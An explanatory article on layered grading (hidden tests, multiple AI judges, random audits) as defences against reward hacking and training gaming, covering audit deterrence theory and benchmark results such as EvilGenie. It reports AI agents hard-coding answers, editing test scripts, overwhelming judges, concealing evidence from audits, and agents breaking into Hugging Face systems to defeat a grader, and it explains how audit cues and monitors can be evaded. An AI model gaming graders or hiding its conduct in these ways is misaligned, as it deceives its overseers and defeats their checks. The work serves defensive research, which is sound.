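# Hidden tests, multiple AI judges and random human audits as defences against gaming in AI training

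## What layered grading is and what it is meant to prevent

Layered grading means scoring an AI system's work during training with several different checks instead of one. A typical design runs automatic tests, some of them hidden from the system, then has one or more language models read and score the work, and sends a small share of it to a person or to a slower, better check. Developers use several checks because systems trained against a single automatic check often learn to satisfy it without doing the task.

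In reinforcement learning, the training method discussed here, a model receives a prompt, such as a programming problem, and produces a response. A grader scores the response, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The model being trained is called the "policy" because it acts as a rule for choosing outputs. A grader can be anything that returns a score: a test suite that runs the model's code, a reward model (a second network that predicts how people would rate an output), a language model instructed to judge responses, or a person. In mathematics and coding, the grader is now often an automatic verifier, which returns 1 if it accepts a response and 0 if it doesn't.

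Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, explain the weakness of this set-up by dividing the responses that a verifier accepts into correct responses and accepted errors, which pass the verifier but fail the intended task. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) Code that passes the available tests but breaks on inputs the tests omit is an accepted error. If g is the probability that the policy produces a correct response and h is the probability that it produces an accepted error, training maximises g + h, regardless of how that total is split. If a policy moves from g = 0.5 and h = 0.1 to g = 0.2 and h = 0.7, its reward rises from 60% to 90% while its correctness falls from 50% to 20%.

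Accepted errors can also make further errors more likely. The policy generates its own training data, so errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of the accepted responses. Other things being equal, a larger share pushes the policy more strongly towards producing errors. Moya and colleagues identify another term that can add to this effect or counteract it, depending on whether the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour errors over correct responses. In their experiment with a language model, verifier reward rose while correctness fell.

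Closer study of the same grader's scores would not have exposed the problem. Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of information about correctness, the complete training record, including every prompt, response, score and gradient, looks statistically the same whether or not the accepted responses contain errors. This does not rule out a person spotting errors by reading the responses, because a reader brings in other information. A defence therefore needs information from outside the grader, which is the basic reason for adding layers.

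A policy often drifts towards errors because that is easier than learning to answer well. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from medical questions, where the grader adds up scores for a list of criteria, called a rubric. A correct triage decision and a reminder to stay hydrated earn the same score, but the decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy does not reliably have, while earlier training has already made the reminder almost effortless. The paper also reports a check that required no training, in which researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward substantially, whereas a paraphrase that kept the meaning moved it by only about one point.

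### Reward hacking and training gaming

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in the grader instead of doing the intended task. In many of the best-known cases, the model found the flaw without any insight. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a boat that circled to collect power-ups instead of finishing its race, and a simulated claw that fooled a human observer by hovering in front of the ball it was supposed to grab. Simple algorithms found these behaviours by chance, and training kept them because they scored well. Much larger models can learn to exploit flaws in the same way. In 2026 OpenAI traced ChatGPT's frequent mentions of goblins to a reward model for a "Nerdy" persona, which happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. ChatGPT could have learned this habit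 without knowing that a reward model existed.

An AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output, can also be gamed. In training experiments for *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, the agent learned to put strings of increasingly complex code into its tool calls. These overwhelmed the judge, which accepted work it should have rejected. Trial and error would be enough to produce this behaviour. Some early outputs contain code, the judge accepts them, and the next round of outputs contains more.

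Training gaming, by contrast, requires the model to know something about its situation. The idea of "playing the training game" dates from 2022, when Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described a hypothetical model called Alex. Alex understands that it is a machine learning model in training, knows what its human raters look for and where they go wrong, and knowingly disregards their intent whenever doing so earns more reward. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's political biases affect essay marks.

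Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, turned this into a definition. A training gamer is a model that understands the process that trains it and explicitly aims at some part of the process that assigns reward. He compares it to an engineer who tries to get good performance reviews instead of trying to make good widgets. The engineer might simply like good reviews or might want the raise that follows, and Carlsmith counts the corresponding models as training gamers in both cases.

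Hacking and gaming can each occur without the other. The boat hacks its reward without gaming. A model that does careful, honest work only because it expects the grader to check for it is gaming, but this can't be detected from any score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) make much the same distinction in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They exclude the boat from what they call reward-seeking, and add that the boundary is not sharp because awareness of one's situation comes in degrees.

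The distinction matters because gaming draws on overseer modelling, which is a model's reasoning about who or what grades it, what they check and what they miss. (Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research use "metagaming" for a closely related idea, reasoning about oversight that lies outside the task's own story.) Blind search is good at finding the flaw in one grader. People who use layered grading hope that blind search will rarely find an output that exploits flaws in several different graders at once, so that a successful hack would require understanding the whole grading process. They also hope that this understanding is hard to gain.

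### The layers, and where to put them

Hidden tests check work that has already passed the visible tests, and the policy cannot see them while it works. Official test suites for well-known software are public, so an agent could write the expected outputs into its code. For this reason, the upgrade tasks in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, also use altered versions of those tests, whose expected outputs the agent has never seen. One example is test data for the Ethereum blockchain with changed balances and limits. The expected outputs also have to be protected while the agent's code runs, so the grader runs it under a restricted account that can neither read them nor write to the file that holds the reward. The grader then shuts down the agent's processes before it computes a score.

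AI judges assess what tests cannot easily check, such as whether a program solves the general problem or only the cases it was given. A developer can use several judges and combine their scores by average, minimum or vote. A developer can also add criteria to a judge. *Gaia2* reports that adding a general style check to its judge stopped the embedded-code exploit.

The remaining layer is the audit, a stronger and more expensive check that applies to only some outputs. A person or a better automatic grader may carry it out. Whether auditing one output in fifty can deter cheating depends on the size of the penalty and the gain from cheating. The arithmetic is in the next section.

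For each layer, the developer has to decide whether to use its verdict in the reward or only as a measurement. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, uses invented numbers to show why this choice matters. Suppose 10% of the models a company trains are aligned, meaning they have the aims their developers intended. A test passes 90% of the aligned models and 10% of the misaligned ones, and a misaligned model can learn to pass it with a very small change. If the company trains against the test, the final model will pass, but the chance that it is aligned is probably still only 10%, because training has taught the misaligned models to pass. If the company instead keeps the test until the end, discards every model that fails and starts again with a new idea, a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

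Out of 100 models, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass the reserved test, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. According to a footnote in the post, a few decent, independent detectors could work as well as one very good one. The same numbers support this: if two such tests are used, 8.1 aligned and 0.9 misaligned models pass both, so 90% of those that pass are aligned. The advantage of keeping the test in reserve depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, about 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

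A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the strict separation between signals for training and signals for validation. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many rough indicators of alignment, and that some checks do more good inside the reward than outside it. Both posts discuss whole models, while layered grading mostly scores single outputs, but the same trade-off applies. A check has to be part of the reward to steer training, but once it is, it begins to lose its value as evidence. For example, Rogero notes that if monitors that read a model's written reasoning are built into the reward, models can learn to disguise that reasoning while they go on hacking.

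Developers can also choose whether to hold out the test data or the grader itself. Fresh problems scored by the same grader will expose a policy that has memorised answers, but not one that has learned the grader's weaknesses, because the grader still has them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and also scored the answers with a stronger panel of judges that took no part in training. On the evaluation set, the training grader's scores rose sharply, which would have looked like success on its own, but the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. Among the criteria for which the training grader newly gave credit, the share that the panel considered wrongly credited rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. These figures are conservative because they rely on the panel's unanimous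 verdict.

### How the layers multiply

Suppose that a certain kind of hack always passes the visible tests. It passes the hidden tests 30% of the time, and each of two AI judges misses it 20% of the time. The developer rejects an output if any layer objects. Out of 1,000 such hacks, 300 survive the hidden tests, 60 of those get past one judge, and 12 get past the other as well:

1 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.012, or 1.2%.

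This is the attraction of layered grading in one line. None of the layers is very good, and together they stop nearly everything.

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that a hack that fools one layer is no more likely than any other to fool the next. If the two judges miss exactly the same hacks, the second judge catches nothing new and 6% get through. If, in addition, every hack that fools the judges also passes the hidden tests, 20% get through. The same individual error rates can produce anything from zero to 20%, depending on how far the layers share a blind spot, a kind of error that all of them miss. How far real AI judges share blind spots is an empirical question covered in a later section.

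The rule for combining verdicts also affects how easily a policy can learn to game the grading. If the reward were the average of the four scores, a hack that fooled only the visible tests would still earn a quarter of the full reward, and the policy could learn to beat the remaining layers one at a time. Blind search works well when partial success is rewarded in this way. An all-or-nothing rule removes the partial rewards, but it also rejects good work whenever one layer wrongly fails it.

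Even if only 1.2% of hacks pass the graders, hacking can be rewarded more than honest work. On a hard problem, the policy's honest attempts might succeed 1% of the time. If the graders accept every one of those successes, the average reward is 0.010 for an honest attempt and 0.012 for a hack. The problem is worse under GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those scoring above the group's average. In a group of sixteen hacks, at least one passes about 18% of the time, and the update then reinforces it. The 1.2% also applies only to a fixed population of hacks. Training reinforces the twelve in a thousand that pass, so the next thousand will look more like them.

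### The claim and the main objection

The case for layered grading as a defence against gaming comes down to three premises:

1. The layers catch hacks that a single grader misses.
2. Catching them changes what training reinforces, so that doing the task becomes the better-paid strategy.
3. The policy cannot cheaply infer what the layers are and where they fail.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. The panel in the rubric study caught a great deal of hacking but did not affect what the policies learned, because its verdicts were not part of the reward. When hidden tests do count towards the reward, every score reveals a little about them, and over thousands of attempts a policy may adapt to them without any reasoning about tests. The layers may also be weaker than they look, since *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also finds that a stronger training grader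 reduces hacking without ending it.

The main objection is that layers catch many hacks but may leave policies that still game the grading. Cotra argues that ordinary remedies, such as more thoughtful raters, more varied training situations and deliberate tests of bad behaviour, would change how the model, Alex, games its training but wouldn't stop it from doing so. More thoughtful raters would give Alex an incentive to manipulate them, and artificial tests would give it an incentive to work out how likely it is that it is being tested. In her analysis, straightforward honesty can at best score as well as gaming, and only if training contains no situation in which Alex could realise that dishonesty would earn more reward.

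Layered grading could select for policies that are good at predicting their overseers. A policy that hacks without predicting whether it will succeed gets caught, and training discourages it. A policy with a good model of its overseers hacks only when it expects to succeed and works honestly the rest of the time, so if its model is accurate, it never earns less reward than an honest policy of equal skill. Extra layers give this policy fewer chances to hack, but they also remove competing policies that hack less carefully. Training could therefore produce a policy that hacks less often but understands oversight better than any policy a single grader would have produced.

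Højmark and colleagues note that an aligned policy and one that correctly anticipates the grader can behave identically in training, which leaves training with nothing to penalise. They also measured how far OpenAI's model o3 followed the grader at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of the model on invented documents describing what the grader rewards. A late version broke an explicit promise to finish its task 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to what it believes the grader rewards. However, the study covered one run of one model family and did not compare layered with single grading,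 so it does not show whether layers speed up or slow down this effect.

Carlsmith gives a reason to doubt that selection must favour a model that games its training, since gaming takes extra thought. His concern is with models that do this to gain power later. He considers the decision to do so fairly easy, and in a toy calculation it uses ten of at most ten thousand serial steps of computation, about 0.1%. Repeatedly checking whether it is safe to defect would take more computation, he thinks. A policy facing several layers of grading would have similar extra work, because it has to judge which layers are present and which hacks would pass all of them. Developers can try to add to this work, and Carlsmith mentions time pressure, requiring models to reason in writing that people can read, and making real opportunities hard to tell apart from traps. A random audit is somewhat like such a trap.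 If the draw takes place after the policy has submitted its work, the policy cannot work out beforehand whether a given output will be checked, although it may still learn how often checks occur.

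## Theory: when random audits make gaming unprofitable

As the previous section explained, the training record of a single fixed verifier looks the same whether or not the accepted answers contain errors. A developer who suspects that a policy earns reward for wrong answers therefore cannot tell from that record alone. Moya and colleagues prove two further results, on identifying the errors and on reducing them.

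All three results rest on the same idea. If the verifier accepts two answers to a prompt, X and Y, it returns 1 for both, whether only X is right, only Y is right, or both are. Training therefore runs the same way and leaves the same record in each case (Proposition 4.1).

A developer who knows that some accepted answers are wrong still cannot reliably tell which ones from the record. For any method of labelling accepted answers from the record, and any accepted answer, there is an assignment of right and wrong that fits everything the verifier has returned and makes the method mislabel that answer at least half the time (Proposition 4.2). Reducing errors without identifying them runs into the same problem. An adjustment that suppresses Y and preserves X helps if Y is the error and does harm if X is, and no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed in both cases to reduce errors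 without losing correct answers (Proposition 4.3). This applies to regularisation, the common practice of limiting how far training moves the policy, because it uses only the policy and the verifier.

These worst-case results cover every assignment of right and wrong consistent with the verifier, including contrived ones, so they rule out guarantees but not good guesses. A developer can still use knowledge from outside the record, such as the fact that programs full of hard-coded answers are usually wrong. The proofs also assume that the verifier never changes and never rejects a correct answer. The third result models training as gradient flow, a smooth climb along the exact gradient of the reward, whereas real training takes noisy steps of finite size.

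An audit supplies the missing information. Once a reviewer establishes that Y is wrong, the developer can rule out every assignment that counts Y as correct, and suppressing Y no longer risks suppressing something correct. The developer can also penalise failed audits, which can discourage gaming even in outputs that nobody audits.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose that an honest attempt earns h on average and that a gamed output earns g if nobody catches it. (The letters now stand for rewards, not for probabilities.) The developer audits each output with probability p. An audit of a gamed output detects the gaming with probability d, in which case the output loses its reward and pays a fine F. A gamed output therefore earns g with probability 1 − pd and −F with probability pd, which averages out at

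g − pd(g + F).

Gaming stops paying when this is less than h, which means when

pd > (g − h)/(g + F).

The numerator is the gain from gaming, and the denominator is the loss when an audit detects it. If g = 1, h = 0.6 and audits always detect gaming, the developer must audit more than 40% of outputs when the only penalty is the lost reward. With a fine of 1 the threshold falls to 20%, and with a fine of 5 to about 7%. The following table adds a weaker auditor and a much harder task.

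| Fine F | h = 0.6, d = 1 | h = 0.6, d = 0.5 | h = 0.01, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 80% | 99% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 6.7% | 13.3% | 16.5% |

Audit probability and detection rate matter only through their product, so halving the detection rate doubles the number of audits required. If the detection rate is too low, no number of audits can deter gaming. For example, with d = 0.3, h = 0.6 and no fine, gaming is still profitable even if the developer audits every output.

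The last column is for a problem that the policy can honestly solve once in a hundred attempts. Such problems need the most auditing, because an honest attempt earns so little reward on average. One remedy is to give the policy partial credit for admitting that it could not solve the problem. If the admission earns 0.5, the threshold with a fine of 1 falls from 49.5% to 25%. But giving up then earns more reward on average than trying, on every problem that the policy would solve less than half the time.

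### Fewer audits, larger fines

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) traces this reasoning to a 1968 paper by the economist Gary Becker. Becker modelled offenders as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance of detection and the severity of the punishment. Deterrence depends on the chance multiplied by the severity, so an enforcer can reduce one by increasing the other. In the first column's example, auditing slightly more than 4% of outputs deters gaming if the fine is 9, and slightly more than 0.4% is enough if the fine is 99. Since inspections are expensive and raising a fine costs little, the obvious policy is to inspect rarely and punish heavily.

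This substitution soon reaches its limits with people, because they have limited wealth and must be willing to take part (Gans and Holden, 2026, *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*). An AI developer writes the training objective and can choose the size of the penalty, so rare audits look more promising for AI than they did for tax or crime.

False accusations weaken the case for heavy fines. If an audit wrongly condemns an honest output with probability e, honest work also risks the fine, and when the fine is large, gaming is unprofitable roughly when p(d − e)F > g − h. An auditor that catches 60% of gamed outputs and condemns 20% of honest ones therefore deters gaming about as well as one that catches 40% and never condemns an honest output. If e is as large as d, no fine deters gaming.

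Two field experiments have tested the basic prediction on people. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads. Telling some villages in advance that government auditors would certainly come, when the usual chance was about 4%, reduced missing expenditure by about eight percentage points. Much of the loss remained, however, and the audited projects employed more relatives of officials, so some of the misconduct may have changed form. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues ran a tax audit experiment in Denmark and found almost no evasion on income that employers and banks report directly to the tax authority, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reports. Letters threatening an audit raised self-reported income but had no effect on income reported by employers and banks.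 For an AI model in training, the nearest equivalent to that outside reporting is probably a log that the model cannot edit.

### Cues that give an audit away

The calculation so far assumes that every output faces the same chance of an audit. Suppose the developer audits 25% of episodes and sets a fine of 1. The audit rate is above the 20% threshold, so gaming is unprofitable. Now suppose a visible feature, such as a slower response from a tool, appears in 80% of audited episodes and 10% of unaudited ones.

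Out of 1,000 episodes, 250 are audited. The cue is missing from 50 of these and from 675 of the 750 unaudited episodes. When the cue is missing, the chance of an audit is therefore 50/725, or about 7%, which is far below the threshold. When the cue is present, the chance is 73%. The best strategy is to work honestly when the cue appears and to game the rest of the time, about 72% of episodes. This earns 0.79 on average, while consistent honesty earns 0.60.

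The audit results would also make gaming look rarer than it is. The 250 audits find gaming in 50 episodes, a rate of 20%, but the true rate is more than three times as high.

The developer could audit more than 53% of episodes or raise the fine above 4.8, since either change makes gaming unprofitable even when the cue is absent. Neither helps if the cue is present in every audited episode, because an episode without it is then certain not to be audited. It is better to remove the cue, and the surest way is to randomly select episodes for audit after the policy has submitted its work. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) notes that such an audit cannot leak before the action it covers. Even then, the audit rate has to be similar across tasks. If reviewers usually pick long programs, program length is itself a cue.

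Another line of theory relies mainly on the AI's uncertainty about whether a task is real or a test. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* examines what happens if a developer can hide this from the AI. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A new paper on the economics of AI alignment* (2024) describes the same kind of model, in which the developer cannot punish the AI. The developer can only run simulated tasks and prevent the AI from remembering how many it has seen. A misaligned AI must then either misbehave during tests, which exposes it, or behave well in deployment in case that is a test too. An AI that misbehaves at random on one task in ten would go undetected through twenty tests only 12% of the time. With enough tests, the developer can screen out or discipline a misaligned AI as reliably as the developer wants. The abstract adds that screening still works if the AI sees some clues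 to whether a task is real, so the tests need not look exactly like real work.

### Audits of an agent that can hide the evidence

Gans and Holden extend Becker's model by letting the agent conceal a violation as well as commit one. Their main result is that rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives concealment and the agent cannot find out in advance whether it will be audited. Market Business News' summary of the paper, *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase*, lists a third condition, that the provider can write strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

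Extending the earlier example (with g = 1, h = 0.6, F = 1 and d = 1) shows why these conditions matter. Suppose the policy can give up 0.1 of reward to hide the evidence of its gaming, so that an audit detects it only 20% of the time. At an audit rate of 25%, open gaming earns 0.5, less than the honest reward of 0.6, but concealed gaming earns 0.8. To make concealed gaming unprofitable, the developer would have to audit more than 75% of outputs or raise the fine above 5.

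If the policy can erase the evidence completely, concealed gaming earns 0.9 regardless of the audit rate and the fine. Gans and Holden conclude that the provider then needs another deterrent. It can make concealment take more effort, remove some ways to conceal, or reduce the gain from breaking the rule, for instance by giving credit for stopping. In the example, stopping would have to earn more than 0.9.

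Gans and Holden also find that stronger auditing makes the remaining violations better hidden. In the example too, concealment lowers a gaming policy's expected payoff when audits are very rare, but raises it once the audit rate exceeds about 6%. If a developer raises the audit rate and sees fewer failed audits, the policy may be gaming less or hiding it better. The developer can't tell which from the failure rate alone, and so needs an independent record of what the policy did.

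The paper applies this to an incident of July 2026, when agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Gans and Holden, many of the agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means, but they expected the grader to check whether they had used the intended method, so they kept attacking other systems in search of a way to defeat that check. OpenAI's internal grader made no such check. For an agent that reasons about oversight, the audit probability in the formula is the one the agent believes, and here that belief led the agents to try to hide what they had done rather than stop. The model is purely theoretical, and Gans and Holden did not test their remedies on working agents.

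### When the auditor also responds to incentives

In an inspection game, the inspector and the inspected each respond to the other, whereas so far the developer has chosen an audit rate and kept to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the inspector's side with an auditor who can examine 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80% chance of finding a fault in a control that has one, if it is examined. A given fault then has a 32% chance of being found in one annual audit and a 69% chance over three. The book recommends improving detection and targeting before adding auditors, arguing that automated checks raise the detection rate at almost no extra cost.

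The chance of detection accumulates over repeated audits, which matters in training because a policy may use the same exploit hundreds of times. If each use has a 1% chance of detection, the developer has about a 95% chance of discovering an exploit used 300 times. A 1% chance per use is too low to deter gaming at any of the fines in the table above, but it is enough for the developer to find the flaw and fix the grader.

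Agarwal and colleagues study the two-sided game with a "solver" that answers prompts and an "auditor" that decides which answers to escalate for a fuller check. Both are models in training. The auditor earns a reward for catching a bad answer, pays a cost for each audit and pays a further cost if the answer turns out to be good. Under these rewards, no fixed pair of pure strategies is stable. If the solver is always honest, audits are a waste and the auditor stops making them. The solver can then misbehave freely, which makes auditing worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which

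- the honest share of answers is (catch reward − audit cost)/(catch reward + false-alarm cost), and
- the audit rate is the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the difference in its reward between passing and failing an audit.

In equilibrium, the audit rate equals the earlier deterrence threshold, which is (g − h)/(g + F) when audits always detect gaming. More surprisingly, the share of honest answers does not depend on the solver's penalty. If the catch reward is 1, the audit cost 0.1 and the false-alarm cost 0.5, then 60% of answers are honest. Raising the solver's penalty from 1 to 5 cuts the audit rate from 20% to about 7% but leaves honesty at 60%, because the auditor responds by checking less. Raising the auditor's catch reward to 5 increases honesty to 89%.

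This contradicts Becker's advice only if the auditor is free to audit less. In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) prove that when an authority commits to its audit probabilities in advance, larger penalties can only improve its results. In layered grading, a random-number generator should therefore choose the audits. An AI judge that learns when to escalate, or a human team rewarded for finding problems, may check less when a policy has behaved well for a while.

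Agarwal and colleagues also note that training does not generally lead the two models to the equilibrium. The models adjust gradually and can keep moving around it. The researchers therefore use an outer algorithm that monitors the outcomes and keeps changing the rewards to try to keep the pair near honest answers and few audits. In experiments with the model Qwen2.5-7B on programming problems, this reduced hallucinated answers by up to 52% compared with the best baselines. It also kept the solver from declining to answer nearly everything, as it did when trained alone.

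### Choosing which outputs to audit

Auditing every output at the same rate is simple but may be wasteful. Das and colleagues ask how an authority should distribute its audits when different claims bring different rewards. Their setting is social benefits and credit, where each applicant has a true type, reports a type and receives a payment that depends on the report. An audit reveals whether the report is false. If u is what a liar can expect to gain from a false claim, the audit probability that holds the liar to that gain is

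(payment − u)/penalty.

This is the general form of the deterrence threshold, with the penalty including repayment of what the applicant received. The authority should audit each type of claim just enough to make all false claims equally unattractive. If the penalty is the same for every claim, larger claims need more audits. In one of the paper's examples, an honest low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4 if audited. The authority has to audit more than 25% of high claims. At exactly 25%, applicants are indifferent, and Das and colleagues assume that indifferent applicants choose whatever is worst for the authority. Because there is no smallest number above 25%, an exact optimum can fail to exist, as they prove. They offer a fast algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired.

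They also show that audits divide the applicants at a threshold. Those whose honest payment exceeds what the best available lie would earn tell the truth, and the rest lie. In training, the audit rate therefore determines which problems a policy games. With g = 1, a fine of 1 and pd = 20%, gaming earns 0.6 on every problem, so it remains the better strategy wherever the policy would honestly solve the problem less than 60% of the time. A developer who knows roughly how hard each problem is could audit the hard ones more often, provided that the higher rate is the same for all of them.

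Das and colleagues find that, under their assumptions, adjusting audits to the reports that come in has no advantage over setting audit probabilities in advance. If the mix of applicants is unknown and changes from round to round, an authority can learn good probabilities over time, and its average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* that adjusting audits to an individual report can do harm. They ask a model how strongly each part of its input influenced its answer, then check the report by changing one part at a time to see whether the answer changes. Each check costs money, so the natural rule is to check the parts that the model calls important. But the checks are noisy. If changing a part truly changes the answer half the time and the checker makes three attempts, even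 a perfectly truthful report has an expected squared error of about 0.08, and the model loses that amount on average whenever a check occurs. The model can avoid all checks, and so lose nothing, by reporting that no part was important.

A bonus for reporting influential parts creates the opposite problem, because it rewards the model for claiming influence for parts that had none. Making the checks independent of the report works, because noise then lowers the model's reward by the same amount whatever it reports, and telling the truth is its best response. Zhang and colleagues prove that a mixed rule can also make telling the truth better than reporting nothing. The rule selects some checks at random and directs the rest at whatever looks important. When they gave five commercial models the choice and spelled out the payoffs, the models switched almost completely between suppression and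 truth as the audit rule changed. Because these models were given an explicit description of the incentives, it is uncertain how quickly an ordinary policy would discover them in training.

The same incentive exists wherever a policy controls what triggers an audit. If low stated confidence triggers one, the policy can learn to sound confident. Targeting may still catch more gaming per audit, so the sensible compromise is to target some audits and draw the rest at random from all outputs.

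### Reasoning agents and gradient updates

Becker's offender foresees punishment. *Deviant Machines* (2026), which applies criminology to AI incidents, finds nothing in its record that corresponds to deterrence in this sense. But a policy in training need not foresee anything. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" to mean only that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely, without implying that the model thinks about rewards. On this reading, the deterrence condition is that gamed outputs earn less reward on average than honest ones. When it holds, training tends to make gamed outputs rarer. The cue calculation also applies, because a policy rewarded for gaming in episodes without the cue can learn the association without knowing what an audit is.

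Becker's exchange of frequency for severity carries over less easily to training. A reasoning agent can be deterred by the mere prospect of a fine, but training changes a model's behaviour only through fines that are actually imposed, and rare fines make that signal noisy. At the thresholds given earlier, a 20% audit rate with a fine of 1 and a 0.4% rate with a fine of 99 both reduce the average reward for gaming to 0.6. Estimating that average with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 260 gamed outputs in the first case and about 16,000 in the second.

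Some training methods can also remove the extra effect of a larger fine. Many implementations of GRPO divide each output's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If a group has sixteen gamed outputs, and fifteen earn 1 while an audit catches the sixteenth, the caught output scores −3.9 after this division and the rest score +0.26, whether the fine is 1 or 99. In training experiments for *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected fine.

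The sixteen scores also add up to zero. The update discourages the caught output and slightly encourages the fifteen others, which were gamed in the same way, so there is no overall pressure against gaming. That pressure arises only in groups that contain some honest outputs. If the policy produces an honest output once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 2% of groups of sixteen contain one. Audits should therefore start early, before honest outputs become rare.

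Moya and colleagues avoid this difficulty by using audits as information instead of as a threat. Their method takes the accepted errors that audits have found and adjusts the policy to make those errors less likely. It removes from this adjustment any part that would change how fast total acceptance grows. Since every accepted answer is either correct or an error, whatever probability the adjustment takes from errors then goes to correct answers. If q is the share of errors among accepted answers, they prove that at time t

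q(t) ≤ e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D/4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt)).

Here λ is the strength of the correction, κ measures how effectively it acts on the errors, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors from the verifier's reward. The initial share of errors fades, but constant pressure can leave a remaining share of up to D/(4λκ). If D = 0.2 and λκ = 1, that is 5%. The theorem assumes that the audits cover every accepted error the policy still produces, which no random sample can guarantee. Partial audits can be enough if the errors they find resemble those they miss, and the method worked in a small language model with a quarter of accepted answers audited.

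Under either approach, a policy may learn to produce outputs that escape detection instead of learning to be honest. *Deviant Machines* compares this to "restrictive deterrence", the criminologists' term for when offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend but continue to offend. It warns that a training penalty may teach evasion unless developers keep the signals they penalise separate from the signals they monitor.

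If a model reasons about its graders, a developer can try to influence it just by announcing audits. Early evidence that this works is weak. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), an experiment on cheating in programming tasks, a stated threat of review deterred only one of the registered models, while one sentence stating the rule ended the cheating in all of them.

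## Benchmark evidence: hidden tests

Like audits, hidden tests give a developer information that the visible grader doesn't, but they take so little effort to run that the developer can use them on every output. The standard measure compares the pass rate on tests the agent can see with the pass rate on hidden tests. If a coding agent's programs pass 95% of the visible tests but only 60% of the hidden ones, the agent has probably fitted some of its code to the visible tests instead of solving the problem.

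This inference can fail in two ways. A legitimate program with a bug may pass every visible test but fail a hidden one, which makes it look like a hack. A hack may also pass the hidden tests. This happens most easily when an agent writes a general algorithm that handles most inputs, then adds special cases for the visible tests that the algorithm fails.

Adding hidden tests makes a shortcut less likely to pass but an honest program more likely to fail. Suppose the test inputs are independent draws from one distribution. A shortcut that gives the right answer on 90% of inputs passes all of ten hidden tests 35% of the time, but all of fifty only 0.5% of the time. An honest program that is right on 99% of inputs fails at least one of ten tests about 10% of the time, and at least one of fifty about 39% of the time.

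How much the first error matters depends on how the developer uses the result. If an output that fails a hidden test only loses its reward, a buggy program is treated correctly, because it is wrong. If the developer also imposes a penalty for gaming, some programs will be penalised for gaming when they are merely buggy, which weakens deterrence as the previous section described.

### Hidden tests compared with judges and human review

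Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) measured both errors in *EvilGenie*, a benchmark of 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They first released the benchmark in November 2025 and revised it in May 2026. Each agent had ten minutes in a directory containing the problem statement, a solution template, the visible test cases and the script that runs them, and it could edit all of these files. The researchers held out a random 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents.

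They also checked whether the agent had edited the test files, and had five AI judges read the final program. A person then reviewed every case that any of these methods flagged. The main comparison covered three commercial coding agents: OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI running Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gabor and colleagues distinguish reward hacks, in which the agent hard-codes expected answers or alters the tests, from "heuristic solutions", which use some real method but do not solve the general problem. One might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones. They set aside nine ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some valid answers or contain a mistake. The table totals the three agents' 435 runs on the other 145 problems, with the published percentages converted to counts.

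| | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed visible tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 258 | 4 | 132 |
| Hard-coded answers or altered tests | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Heuristic solution | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Correct solution, test file deleted | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The hidden tests flagged the nine programs in the middle column, four of which were honest. Three of these were too slow and one missed an unusual case, and each failed only one hidden test. Eight programs passed the visible tests by hard-coding or by a heuristic, and the hidden tests caught five of them, including both of the hard-coded ones. The other three were heuristics by Claude Code, which passed because the problem's test cases covered the possible inputs poorly. In another hack that passed every test, Gemini edited the test script, although the program it submitted was correct anyway.

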